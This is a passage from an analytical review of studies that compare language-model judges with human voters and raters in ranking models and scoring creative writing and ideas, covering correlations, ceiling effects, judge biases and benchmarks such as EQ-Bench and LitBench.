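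The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B giving verbal grades, had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts, which means it put about 91% of model pairs in the same order as the voters. A version of GPT-4o reached 0.82, and the tenth-best judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 0.78. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, since Gera and colleagues list each judge under whichever scoring method and way of averaging worked best for it.

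The format of a judge's verdict mattered nearly as much as which model was judging. Numbers and verbal grades generally worked better than comparisons, although GPT-4o was an exception. So the 1-to-5 scores that creativity benchmarks use aren't inherently worse than pairwise votes. Models that judged single answers well also didn't always judge systems well. Han and Kim report that *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divergence when it varied the prompts, judges and methods of comparison.

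In *JuStRank*, as in the marketing study's scoring test, the judges and the voters read different answers to different prompts. Their rankings still reached a tau above 0.8 because the prompts were of the same general kind and the 63 systems ranged widely in quality. GPT-4o judged in both studies, so its low correlations in the marketing study can't come from a general inability to rank language models.

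### A preregistered test with five newer judges

The 2024 results suggested that judges might rank models correctly even if they disagree with people about many individual answers. Han and Kim tested this in 2026. They fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the results, and predicted that the median tau across judges would be above 0.8. With nine systems, a tau above 0.8 allows at most three of the 36 pairs to be in the wrong order.

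The data were 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. In each comparison, a user had voted for one of two answers. Five judges then read the same answers in both orders and chose the one that better served the user's request. A judge's verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order, as in the marketing study.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pairs of systems reversed |
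|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 0.217 | 15 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 0.900 | 4 |

The median tau was 0.667, with a 95% interval of 0.556 to 0.722, so the prediction failed. Removing GPT-6 Luna, the worst judge, raised the median only to 0.778. Results were similar for English and non-English prompts.

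The two Claude models that agreed less with voters were the larger and more capable ones. Han and Kim suggest that stronger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this. Luna's result is also hard to interpret because Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet ran with a little reasoning. Its result could be due to that setting rather than the model.

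A majority vote of the five judges did better than three of them but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. One reason is that the judges tended to disagree with voters on the same comparisons. When the three cheapest judges all picked a winner, all three went against the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. A shared bias could explain this, but so could unusual user preferences, since good judges will all disagree with a user who prefers an answer that most readers would find worse.

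Han and Kim also tested checking one judge against another from a different company, as someone without human votes might do. Users clearly preferred one system in 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each identified the preferred system in 22 of them and got the same remaining pair wrong, so comparing the two judges didn't catch the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right about only seven. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of its errors, but left a conclusion for just eight of the 23 pairs. Someone who sees only that two judges agree can't tell whether the second judge is filtering out errors or repeating them.

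Collecting more verdicts from a poor judge didn't solve the problem either. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reproduce the users' preference reliably in eight pairs and Luna in 16. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to do so in 22 pairs, while it took 50 or more of the users' own votes in eight pairs.

### What the rank correlations hid

Han and Kim simulated judges that had the same rates of ties and agreement as the real ones, but whose disagreements with the voters were random. Every real judge's tau was within the simulated range, so the rank correlations couldn't show whether the real mistakes followed a pattern. Even Luna's tau of 0.167 could have come from a judge with no preference for any system, because Luna agreed with individual votes so rarely and there were only nine systems.

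Grouping the systems by company was more informative. The table shows how much higher or lower a judge scored each company's systems than the voters did, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Company | Places in the voters' ranking | Flash-Lite | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1, 4 | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.081 | −0.114 |
| OpenAI | 2, 3 | +0.125 | +0.099 | −0.019 | −0.074 |
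| Alibaba | 5 | −0.062 | −0.032 | −0.190 | −0.145 |
| Mistral | 6 | −0.105 | −0.066 | −0.159 | −0.125 |
| Anthropic | 7, 8, 9 | −0.110 | −0.104 | +0.101 | +0.245 |

Luna's low correlation comes mostly from the three Anthropic systems, which voters ranked last and Luna scored far higher. Moving those three from the bottom to the top would reverse 18 pairs, and Luna reversed 15. Opus also ranked Anthropic's systems higher than voters did, placing Claude Opus 4 fourth instead of seventh. Luna is an OpenAI model, so a judge can overrate systems from another company.

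Han and Kim conclude that Flash-Lite favours systems by its own maker, Google, but the figures for Flash-Lite and Haiku have another possible explanation. Both judges' differences follow the voters' order of companies exactly, from Google at the top to Anthropic at the bottom. A judge that shared the voters' preferences but applied them more consistently would produce this pattern, because it would give the better systems even more wins and the worse ones even fewer. Gera and colleagues found many such judges and call them decisive. Flash-Lite may still favour Google, but these numbers aren't enough to distinguish that bias from decisiveness. Any such bias would hardly affect its tau, because the voters preferred Google's systems too.

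Han and Kim's study is more comparable to the marketing study's voting test than the 2024 benchmarks are, because in both studies the judges and the people read the same texts. Four of Han and Kim's five judges had a rho of at least 0.78, while the highest of the 27 correlations in the marketing study was 0.63. But one system won at least 60% of the votes in 23 of Han and Kim's 33 pairs, whereas even the first and last marketing models were barely that far apart. Larger differences between systems make a ranking easier to reproduce, so the gap in correlations is roughly what we would expect if judges were equally good at both tasks, though it would also fit judges that are worse at marketing.

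### How EQ-Bench ranks models on creative writing

Creative writing is closer to marketing than technical questions are. The best-known ranking of models by a judge on creative writing is EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model responds to 32 prompts three times, for 96 pieces in total. The prompts focus on things that are difficult for language models, such as humour, romance, the positions of people and objects in a scene, and unusual points of view.

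A Claude Sonnet model then judges the pieces in two stages. It first scores each piece alone against a detailed rubric to give the model that wrote it a provisional rating. It then compares pieces by models with similar ratings, picks a winner on each criterion, and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs. Software turns these results into a rating similar to Elo, in which larger wins count for more, and repeats the process until the ratings settle. Most of the judging therefore compares models that are close in quality, which a single score from 1 to 5 distinguishes poorly.

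The project has also tested which models make good judges. In a 2024 test, EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, candidate judges scored creative writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The judges were evaluated partly on how well their scores correlated with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. This is a reasonable check that a judge can tell strong models from weak ones, but those ratings came from general chat. A judge that recognised the more capable model would have done well even if it couldn't tell good fiction from bad.

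Readers of rankings may not realise that the judge is a model. Evy's *best llms for writing*, a website that combines several leaderboards, attributes the EQ-Bench scores to "trained raters" and shows them alongside votes by people, so a visitor could easily think both are independent human opinions.

### The judge's order and the voters' order

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has a separate leaderboard for creative writing based on human votes. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had ranked 425 models using about 1.5 million votes, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and Gemini 4 Argon second.

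Grok 4.1 Thinking and Grok 4.1 held the first two places among the 13 models on LLM Stats' list of EQ-Bench results in May 2026. Arena's voters put them 85th and 80th. Most of the difference comes from the number of models, since Arena's list includes many that LLM Stats' doesn't. The voters preferred several models from around the same time to both Grok models, including Gemini 3 Pro (14th), Claude Opus 4.5 (33rd) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37th), but first place among 13 models isn't evidence that the judge would have ranked Grok above those three.

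LLM Stats' list can't provide a meaningful rank correlation either, because it evidently mixes EQ-Bench's two kinds of score. The top two models, both versions of Grok, have ratings of about 1,700, while the third-place model, a version of Qwen3, has 87.5%. The order below second place may therefore mean nothing.

The ranking from human votes is also uncertain. The 15th model on Arena's November list is 43 points below the first, so people would choose the first model's writing over the 15th's only about 56% of the time. On the earlier March 2026 leaderboard, Arena gave the range of places each model could plausibly hold. The model in ninth place, with 694 votes, could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. A judge could therefore rank many of the top models differently from Arena and still be consistent with the votes.

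### When expert writers disagreed with the judge

Surge AI makes the strongest case against EQ-Bench's judge. Its leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, is based on more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons of responses by experienced writers, including screenwriters, poets and speechwriters. The writing tasks included emails to landlords, bedtime stories and poems in the style of the 1950s Beats. Gemini 3 Flash came first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

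According to Surge, EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with the expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", compared with about 50% for random guessing. "As little as" suggests that this was the lowest of several results, but Surge doesn't give the others or the number of comparisons behind it. With 100 comparisons, random guessing could easily produce 43%. Surge also reports that many leading AI companies have found EQ-Bench scores to be negatively correlated with good writing, but it doesn't name a company or give a correlation.

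Surge sells human annotation and drew the writers from its own platform, so it benefits if customers distrust model judges. Its examples are still useful because they show the judge's marks on each criterion. One user asked for a short story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model that was then second on EQ-Bench produced a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences. Several of the writers compared it with a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, and all of them preferred the plainer one.

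The judge rated the story full of metaphors higher on seven of nine criteria, including originality and writing quality. It rated Gemini's higher on the other two, avoiding verbosity and avoiding "poetic overload". It had therefore detected the excess the writers complained about but gave it little weight, with 28 plus signs for the first story and 3 for Gemini's. The writers thought the excess spoiled the whole piece. Adding up separate criteria makes it hard to reach that verdict, even if each mark is accurate.

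In another example, a distraught mother asked for help with a text message about leaving her partner. The judge praised one response for its clear organisation and varied sentences, but the expert found it too formal for a text message. The response also promised the partner time with the children, even though the mother was leaving them with him. Surge chose these examples to make its point, so they show how a judge can fail, but not how often.

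Surge complains that EQ-Bench ranked weaker models above Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet. The GPT-5.2 ranking is weak evidence against the judge, because Arena's voters place GPT-5.2 (High) 145th in creative writing, below some older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Surge's complaint about Gemini 3 has more support, because the voters rank that model highly.

Surge is just as critical of Arena, arguing that its users vote after a few seconds and reward polished formatting and confident prose. Yet Surge's writers and Arena's voters agree fairly well. Surge's top three models rank 14th, 33rd and 35th on Arena's November list, far above GPT-5.2 (High), Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which Surge's writers also compared. The two groups disagree mainly about the order of those top three models. Surge's writers put Gemini 3 Flash first, while Arena's voters put it last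 of the three.

Human rankings of models' creative work can also change a lot with the task. Of the models that the advertising professionals compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the highest on Arena's creative writing leaderboard, at 61st, while the two versions of Llama 3.1 405B are 240th and 248th. But the professionals ranked the Llama model third for campaign ideas and Gemini near the bottom. Noise may explain part of this difference, because the professionals' scores were close together. Still, a judge that reproduced Arena's ranking perfectly would have put these two models in the opposite order from the professionals.

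## How well judges agree with people about individual texts

A judge that ranks models well may still be wrong about many individual texts, and how well judges agree with people about those texts has varied widely between studies. The correlation between judges' scores and expert ratings has reached 0.76 for the originality of short solutions to engineering problems, but has been practically zero for surprise in short stories.

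### Stories rated on 11 dimensions

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 115 people and one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum whose users write stories from each other's prompts. Five language models wrote the other half, 20 stories each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The raters didn't know which stories were by people. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, including originality, elaboration, surprise and overall creativity. The judge scored each dimension in a separate conversation so that one score couldn't influence another.

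On the human-written stories, agreement was highest for elaboration, with a tau-b of 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise, and it was not statistically significant for novelty, effectiveness or usefulness. On the AI stories, tau-b is undefined for six dimensions because the judge gave all 100 stories a 5 on each.

A milder ceiling effect also lowered the correlations for the human-written stories. The judge gave them a mean creativity score of 4.90, so if it used whole numbers, at most ten of the 100 stories scored below 5. Even if those were the ten stories that people liked least, tau-b would be only about 0.43, because the other 90 would all have the same score. The observed tau-b was 0.23, about half of that. The ceiling explains less of the result for surprise. The mean surprise score was 4.77, which allows a tau-b of about 0.60, yet the judge's scores had no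 relationship with people's.

The human ratings were noisy too. Each story had an average of 2.2 raters, so one unusual reader could easily move its score by a point. The researchers don't report how well the raters agreed with each other, so it's hard to say how closely another person would have matched these ratings. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers and the stories were available in Italian translation, so some may have read a different version from the judge. The study also tested only one judge, an open model from 2024, and other judges may give fewer 5s.

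### Whether judges prefer AI-written stories

The same study is evidence that judges favour AI-written stories. The table shows the mean scores for five of the 11 dimensions.

| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
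| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. People scored them significantly higher only on elaboration and authenticity, although their average scores for the AI stories were higher on every dimension except surprise. The judge and people differed most clearly on novelty, where the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher and people scored them 0.15 points higher.

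On overall creativity, the evidence that the judge is biased toward AI stories is weaker than its statistically significant result makes it look. AI stories led by 0.10 points in the judge's scores and by 0.11 in people's. Only the judge's difference is significant, because its scores hardly vary. But the judge couldn't give a score above 5, so its preference for the AI stories may be stronger than the 0.10-point lead.

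Llama wrote none of the stories, so the researchers' term for this, self-preference, is inaccurate. The judge preferred either AI writing in general or some quality that the five models' stories shared and the Reddit stories often lacked.

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that ordinary readers can share this preference. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones, and so did 96 people without special training. The ratings of two experts, both psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, generally agreed with automatic measures, which scored the AI stories as less novel,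 surprising and diverse than the human ones.

The experts may have noticed repetition across stories that the other readers had little chance to see. They read all 431 stories, while each of the 96 non-experts read about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. A reader who sees only a few stories could find such a phrase fresh. A judge that scores each story separately has the same disadvantage.

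The three judges agreed closely with each other on creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, with reliabilities between 0.86 and 0.94. The experts' reliabilities ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the dimensions they rated. The judges agreed on a preference that the experts didn't share, so close agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right.

Judges don't always prefer AI writing. In Lu and colleagues' test with film plots, the judge scored human plots higher on average than machine-written ones. A preference for AI writing also matters less when a benchmark compares only models, where the ceiling on scores is the bigger problem. Ranked by the judge's originality scores, all five models in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* would have tied for first.

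### Picking the better of two stories

Asking a judge to choose between two stories avoids the ceiling. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from one Reddit forum. Both stories in a pair responded to the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counted as the one people preferred.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Stories that appear early have longer to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the more popular story was the later one. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose upvote totals were within 25% of each other. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time, so that a judge couldn't do well just by choosing the longer story.

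Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, choosing the more popular story in 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. Bad prompts are unlikely to explain the errors, because the researchers tried several for each family of models and used the one that worked best. Some of the prompts they tried asked directly which story would get more upvotes.

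Training on human preferences helped more than choosing a stronger judge. The researchers trained reward models on another 43,827 pairs from the forum, using the Bradley-Terry formula with a score for each story instead of a strength for each model. The best reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, chose the more popular story 78% of the time.

How the researchers filtered the training data also mattered. A smaller reward model trained on pairs that weren't balanced for length levelled off at 70% accuracy and strongly preferred the longer story. Another type of trained judge became less accurate when it wrote out its reasons before the verdict, dropping from 78% to 72%.

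Nobody measured how often one reader would pick the more popular story, so a figure of 73% or 78% is hard to interpret. Reddit users may also upvote a good joke over a better story. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay.

Both kinds of judge did worse on AI-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd-workers preferred the story selected as best 57% of the time and the one selected as worst 41% of the time. Fein and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge on human-written stories, performed at chance on AI-written ones.

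Some of this drop is due to a harder test. An upvote total combines the opinions of many readers, while each crowd-worker's choice reflects one person's taste. The test also favoured the reward model over Claude, because it used the pairs that the reward model scored furthest apart. But even when choosing between the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64, people disagreed with it about four times in ten.

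### Short literary texts in Persian

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected ratings that let us compare judges with individual people. They used 200 short Persian texts about love, longing and similar themes, many only a sentence long. People had written half and GPT-3.5 the other half. Five graduate students, all native speakers, and seven judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated every text from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, following the same instructions.

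The judges' correlations with the students' average ratings look low, but the students also disagreed with each other a lot. The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how well a sixth student's ratings would have correlated with that average. For originality, the average of the five ratings has a reliability of 0.395, which implies a reliability of about 0.116 for a single student. If the sixth student had the same underlying taste as the others and differed only by noise, the expected correlation would be √(0.116 × 0.395), or about 0.21. The table compares this estimate with the seven judges' average correlation.

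| Dimension | Reliability of the students' average | Average judge | Expected for a sixth student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Elaboration | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Creativity | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

On originality, the average judge agreed with the students better than a sixth student probably would have. It agreed with them much less on attractiveness, but the students' ratings were equally reliable for both, so noise in those ratings can't explain the difference. The estimates for a sixth student may be slightly low, because this measure of reliability counts differences in harshness as disagreement, even though they don't affect a correlation.

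For overall creativity, the judges agreed with the students more on human-written texts than on GPT-3.5's, with mean correlations of 0.34 and 0.20. For originality, the mean correlation was 0.40 on both.

Modarres and colleagues tried adding examples with human scores, taking a majority vote of three judges, and having three judges discuss their scores. None of these more elaborate methods consistently beat the best single judge.

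The judges' scores also depended on how the questions were worded. When the researchers paraphrased the questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated with its old ones at only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration, which is about the same as the average judge's agreement with the students.

A much simpler measure did better on elaboration. The number of different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", had a correlation of 0.67 with the students' elaboration ratings. Given the reliability of those ratings, a perfect measure would be expected to reach only about 0.75. On the human-written texts, this count did significantly better than Claude, the strongest judge overall. In texts this short, more words probably mean more of the sensory and concrete detail that the instructions asked for.

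### Solutions, ideas and lists

Judges have agreed with people most closely on short, practical ideas. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) used students' solutions to engineering and social problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. At least three people with engineering training had rated each solution for originality, and the researchers combined their ratings into one score. Ratings from two inexpensive judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, correlated with this score at 0.60 and 0.67. When the prompt included three example solutions that experts had rated 1, 3 and 5, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76.

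The researchers also had 72 people with science or engineering degrees rate some of the solutions. Their ratings correlated at 0.44 with the experts' combined score, or 0.47 for those who saw the examples. The judges agreed with the experts more closely than the typical degree holder did. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because it pools ratings from dozens of raters, some harsher than others, while each judge rated every solution by the same standard. The researchers also used only problems whose solutions had received every rating from 1 to 5. This ensured a wide range of originality, which tends to raise correlations.

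Besides originality, the judges rated how clever, how uncommon and how remote from everyday ideas each solution was. Adding examples to the prompt raised the correlations between some of these ratings and originality to as high as 0.99, so the judges practically stopped distinguishing between them. Among people, the corresponding correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.67. Laverghetta and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a judge can score originality in short solutions, but a benchmark that reported the other three ratings separately would mostly repeat the originality score.

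Correlations were lower in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three trained raters and six judges scored the creativity of 1,103 ideas that people had proposed for two business problems and for saving water. The judges' correlations with the raters' average ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging the six judges' scores gave a correlation of 0.50, no better than the best single judge.

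The raters' average had a reliability of 0.71 and a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.45, so a fourth rater's scores should correlate with the average at about 0.57. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation was nearly as high. For creativity ratings, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 can therefore be almost as good as another trained rater.

*LLM Discussion* measured how well a model judge agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered four creativity tests, which included listing uses for everyday objects and ways two things are alike, and then judged its own answers. Forty-two people also rated answers online. The table shows Kendall's tau, first between the judge and people's average ratings, then between individual people and the average of the others.

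| Dimension | Judge | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Elaboration | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Fluency | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Flexibility | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The researchers call any tau of 0.3 or more strong, which is generous. Still, the judge did as well as a person on originality and better on fluency and flexibility. A judge may count ideas more consistently than someone rating answers online, and people evidently disagreed about how to divide ideas into categories.

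Elaboration was the exception. One answer to "How are a donkey and a horse alike?" described both animals as future companions for space travellers. The judge gave it 1 for elaboration, while ten people gave it an average of 3.88. The researchers suggest that people were rewarding length. The answer was detailed but said almost nothing about how the animals are alike, so the judge's low score isn't clearly a mistake.

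Part of the agreement in this study may reflect large differences between the methods that produced the answers. For uses of everyday objects, people rated the originality of a single model's answers at 2.50 on average, and that of answers from the researchers' discussion method at 3.84. A judge that scored the discussion answers higher could get a fairly high tau without distinguishing well between answers from the same method.

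### Correlations above 0.9 without human ratings

The highest correlations in this literature are with an "oracle", an order that researchers treated as correct, rather than with human ratings. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024) had four language models each write five common uses, five creative uses and five "highly creative" uses for each of five objects: a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. The same four models then scored all the uses from 1 to 5. Their scores had average correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 with the oracle.

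The oracle ranks uses by which of the three prompts produced them, with every use from the "highly creative" prompt above every use from the "creative" prompt, and those above the common uses. No person rated any of them. For a cotton swab, GPT-4o's common use was removing earwax and its highly creative use was making surgical sutures. To agree with the oracle, a judge only has to recognise that sutures are the less usual idea, but people might find that idea absurd rather than creative.

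Averaging made the task even easier. For each object, the researchers averaged the scores of the five uses a model wrote from the same prompt, which left 12 averages to rank. A judge could match the oracle perfectly by placing these averages in the right three groups, even if it misjudged many individual uses.

The judges were also told to score the qualities that the prompt for highly creative uses had requested. That prompt defined creative ideas as unexpected but feasible, and the judges' instructions repeated the definition almost word for word. The researchers justified the order of the three prompts with an earlier study, but that study had also used a language model to score the results. Al Rabeyah and colleagues thus show that language models can recognise the differences such prompts produce and that the four models largely agree with each other, but the correlations above 0.9 are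 not evidence about whether they agree with people.

### What separates high agreement from low

The table compares the studies that have human ratings or votes. The last column shows how well one person agreed with the others, where this is known or can be estimated. Tau is usually lower than the other coefficients for the same level of agreement. For example, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.73 if scores are roughly normally distributed.

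| Study | Texts | Raters | Judge and people | One person and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laverghetta and colleagues | Short solutions by students | At least three people with engineering training | r = 0.60 to 0.76 | r = 0.44 to 0.47 |
| *LLM Discussion* | Lists and short answers by a model | People online | tau = 0.28 to 0.60 | tau = 0.21 to 0.51 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Short ideas by people | Three trained raters | r = 0.41 to 0.52 | r ≈ 0.57 (estimate) |
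| Modarres and colleagues | Very short literary texts by people and a model | Five graduate students | rho = 0.07 to 0.40 | rho ≈ 0.21 to 0.33 (estimate) |
| Fein and colleagues | Stories of about 550 words by people | Reddit voters | 58% to 73% of pairs | Not measured |
| *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* | Short stories by people | About two readers per story | tau = 0.01 to 0.31 | Not reported |

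Agreement tends to be higher for practical ideas than for literary writing. Text length can't fully explain the difference, because the Persian texts were among the shortest and still had low correlations on some dimensions. Agreement also depends on which quality the judge scores. With the same texts, students and judges, the average correlation was 0.40 for originality but 0.07 for attractiveness.

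Language-model judges don't always agree well with people about originality, though. In the Japanese study by Fukuda and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed well with students about the originality of answers to hypothetical questions, but not of stories. Wang and colleagues' newer judges agreed only weakly with experts about the originality of solutions.

The effect of expertise is harder to isolate because the studies with expert raters also used different tasks. Judges agreed well with engineering-trained raters about engineering solutions. But when Ismayilzada and colleagues had experts and non-experts rate the same stories, the judges shared the non-experts' preference for AI writing. Judges whose scores correlate highly with those of crowd-workers therefore may not agree as well with professional writers or editors.

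A stronger judge can help within one task, as the 58% to 73% range on the Reddit stories shows. Across tasks, the judge's strength seems to matter less than what it judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini did better on engineering solutions than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on Persian literary texts.

Creativity benchmarks score AI-written texts, while much of the best evidence that judges agree with people comes from human-written texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% on human-written stories to chance on AI-written ones, and the judges of the Persian texts agreed less with people about the overall creativity of GPT-3.5's writing. The high agreement in *LLM Discussion* is an exception, but people found large differences between some of the answers in that study. When capable models write on the same prompt, their texts may differ much less. A judge that can tell a dull idea from an original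 one may still fail to predict which of two polished stories people will prefer.

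## Why creativity scores and human preferences can differ

Besides noise in the votes, at least four things could explain the low correlations in the marketing study. Models that do well on creativity tests may not be good at marketing. People may choose ideas for reasons other than originality. Judges may mistake detail or polish for originality. And tastes may vary so much that an average ranking matches few individuals' preferences. More than one of these could be true. The first could explain only the low correlation in the scoring test, because in the voting test the judges and the professionals evaluated the same ideas.

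### Whether creative skill carries over between tasks

*CreativityPrism* tested 17 models on eight tasks in three domains: divergent thinking, creative writing, and logical reasoning, which here means finding unusual solutions to maths and coding problems. It scored the models on 17 metrics and correlated every pair of metrics across the models. The mean correlation was 0.49 for metrics from the same domain and 0.34 for metrics from different domains. Novelty metrics often correlated weakly or negatively with other metrics, including other novelty metrics. It concludes that strength in one domain or dimension "rarely generalizes to others".

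In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 existing text datasets, grouped into six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between scores. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance in the six domain scores, so a model that did well in one domain usually did well in the others.

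Much of this conflict comes from averaging. *CreativityPrism*'s conclusion is about single metrics, while the factor in AGC-Bench comes from domain scores that combine an average of about 11 datasets each. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to one metric. *CreativityPrism* doesn't report the correlations between its domain averages, but it lists the averages themselves, and their correlations are between 0.62 and 0.68. By the same calculation as in AGC-Bench, one factor would explain about 77% of the variance in these domain averages. The 81.5% in AGC-Bench implies a mean correlation between domains of about 0.78, so the two benchmarks differ much less than their conclusions suggest.

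The range of models compared matters at least as much. *CreativityPrism* compares seven large models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with ten smaller open models, and the large ones do better on average in every domain. The table shows how the correlations between domain scores change when each group is analyzed separately.

| Models | Writing and divergent thinking | Writing and reasoning | Divergent thinking and reasoning |
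|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 7 large models | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 10 smaller models | 0.14 | −0.43 | 0.07 |

Among the ten smaller models, skill in one domain is almost unrelated to skill in another. For example, OLMo2-13B has the best writing score of the ten and the second-worst reasoning score. Correlations across seven or ten models are very imprecise, but the gap between the two groups clearly produces much of the agreement across all 17.

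Large differences in general ability between models could produce the single factor in AGC-Bench. Models' overall creativity scores on the benchmark have a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Beaty and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by removing the effect of each model's score on a set of letter-string puzzles, and one factor still explained 76.8% of the variance. But the puzzle scores have a correlation of only 0.55 with the creativity scores, so this adjustment probably leaves much of the effect of general ability in place. The researchers don't report the same analysis with the broader index.

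Shared scoring methods explain a smaller part of the result. If one judge scores stories, jokes and metaphors and favors a certain model's style, that model gains in all three domains. One factor explained 85.5% of the variance across the datasets scored by model judges, and 73.6% across those scored by formulas. Judges may therefore make creativity look more general than it is, but the factor also appears without them. However, the two sets contain different tasks, and many of the formulas check for a correct answer, so their scores may measure competence more than creativity.

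Another reason the novelty metrics in *CreativityPrism* correlate weakly is that each task compares outputs with something different, such as text already on the web or known human solutions. One coding metric measures the share of techniques in a program that no human solution used, whether or not the program works. Mistral 7B solved none of the problems with five added constraints but got a perfect novelty score on them. A negative correlation with that metric therefore isn't good evidence that creative skill fails to transfer.

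Even when there is a strong general factor, a model's rank on a particular task can differ greatly from its overall rank. Beaty and colleagues also ranked 80 of the models on five tasks that they had given to people, including short stories and uses for everyday objects, using automatic measures of novelty and diversity. This ranking correlated at 0.56 with the full benchmark's ranking. Ministral 8B rose from 69th to 3rd, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. Neither benchmark has a separate marketing domain, and there is no reason to expect marketing rankings to be easier to predict than rankings on these tasks.

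Bhat and colleagues could have tested directly whether skill at the marketing task carries over to the creativity test by having the same professionals vote for the creativity-test answers they preferred. The two human rankings would then differ only in the task. If these rankings disagreed more than two rankings from separate halves of the marketing votes do, the skill wouldn't carry over. If they agreed, the low correlations would have to come from GPT-4o or from what it was asked to score.

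### What people choose besides originality
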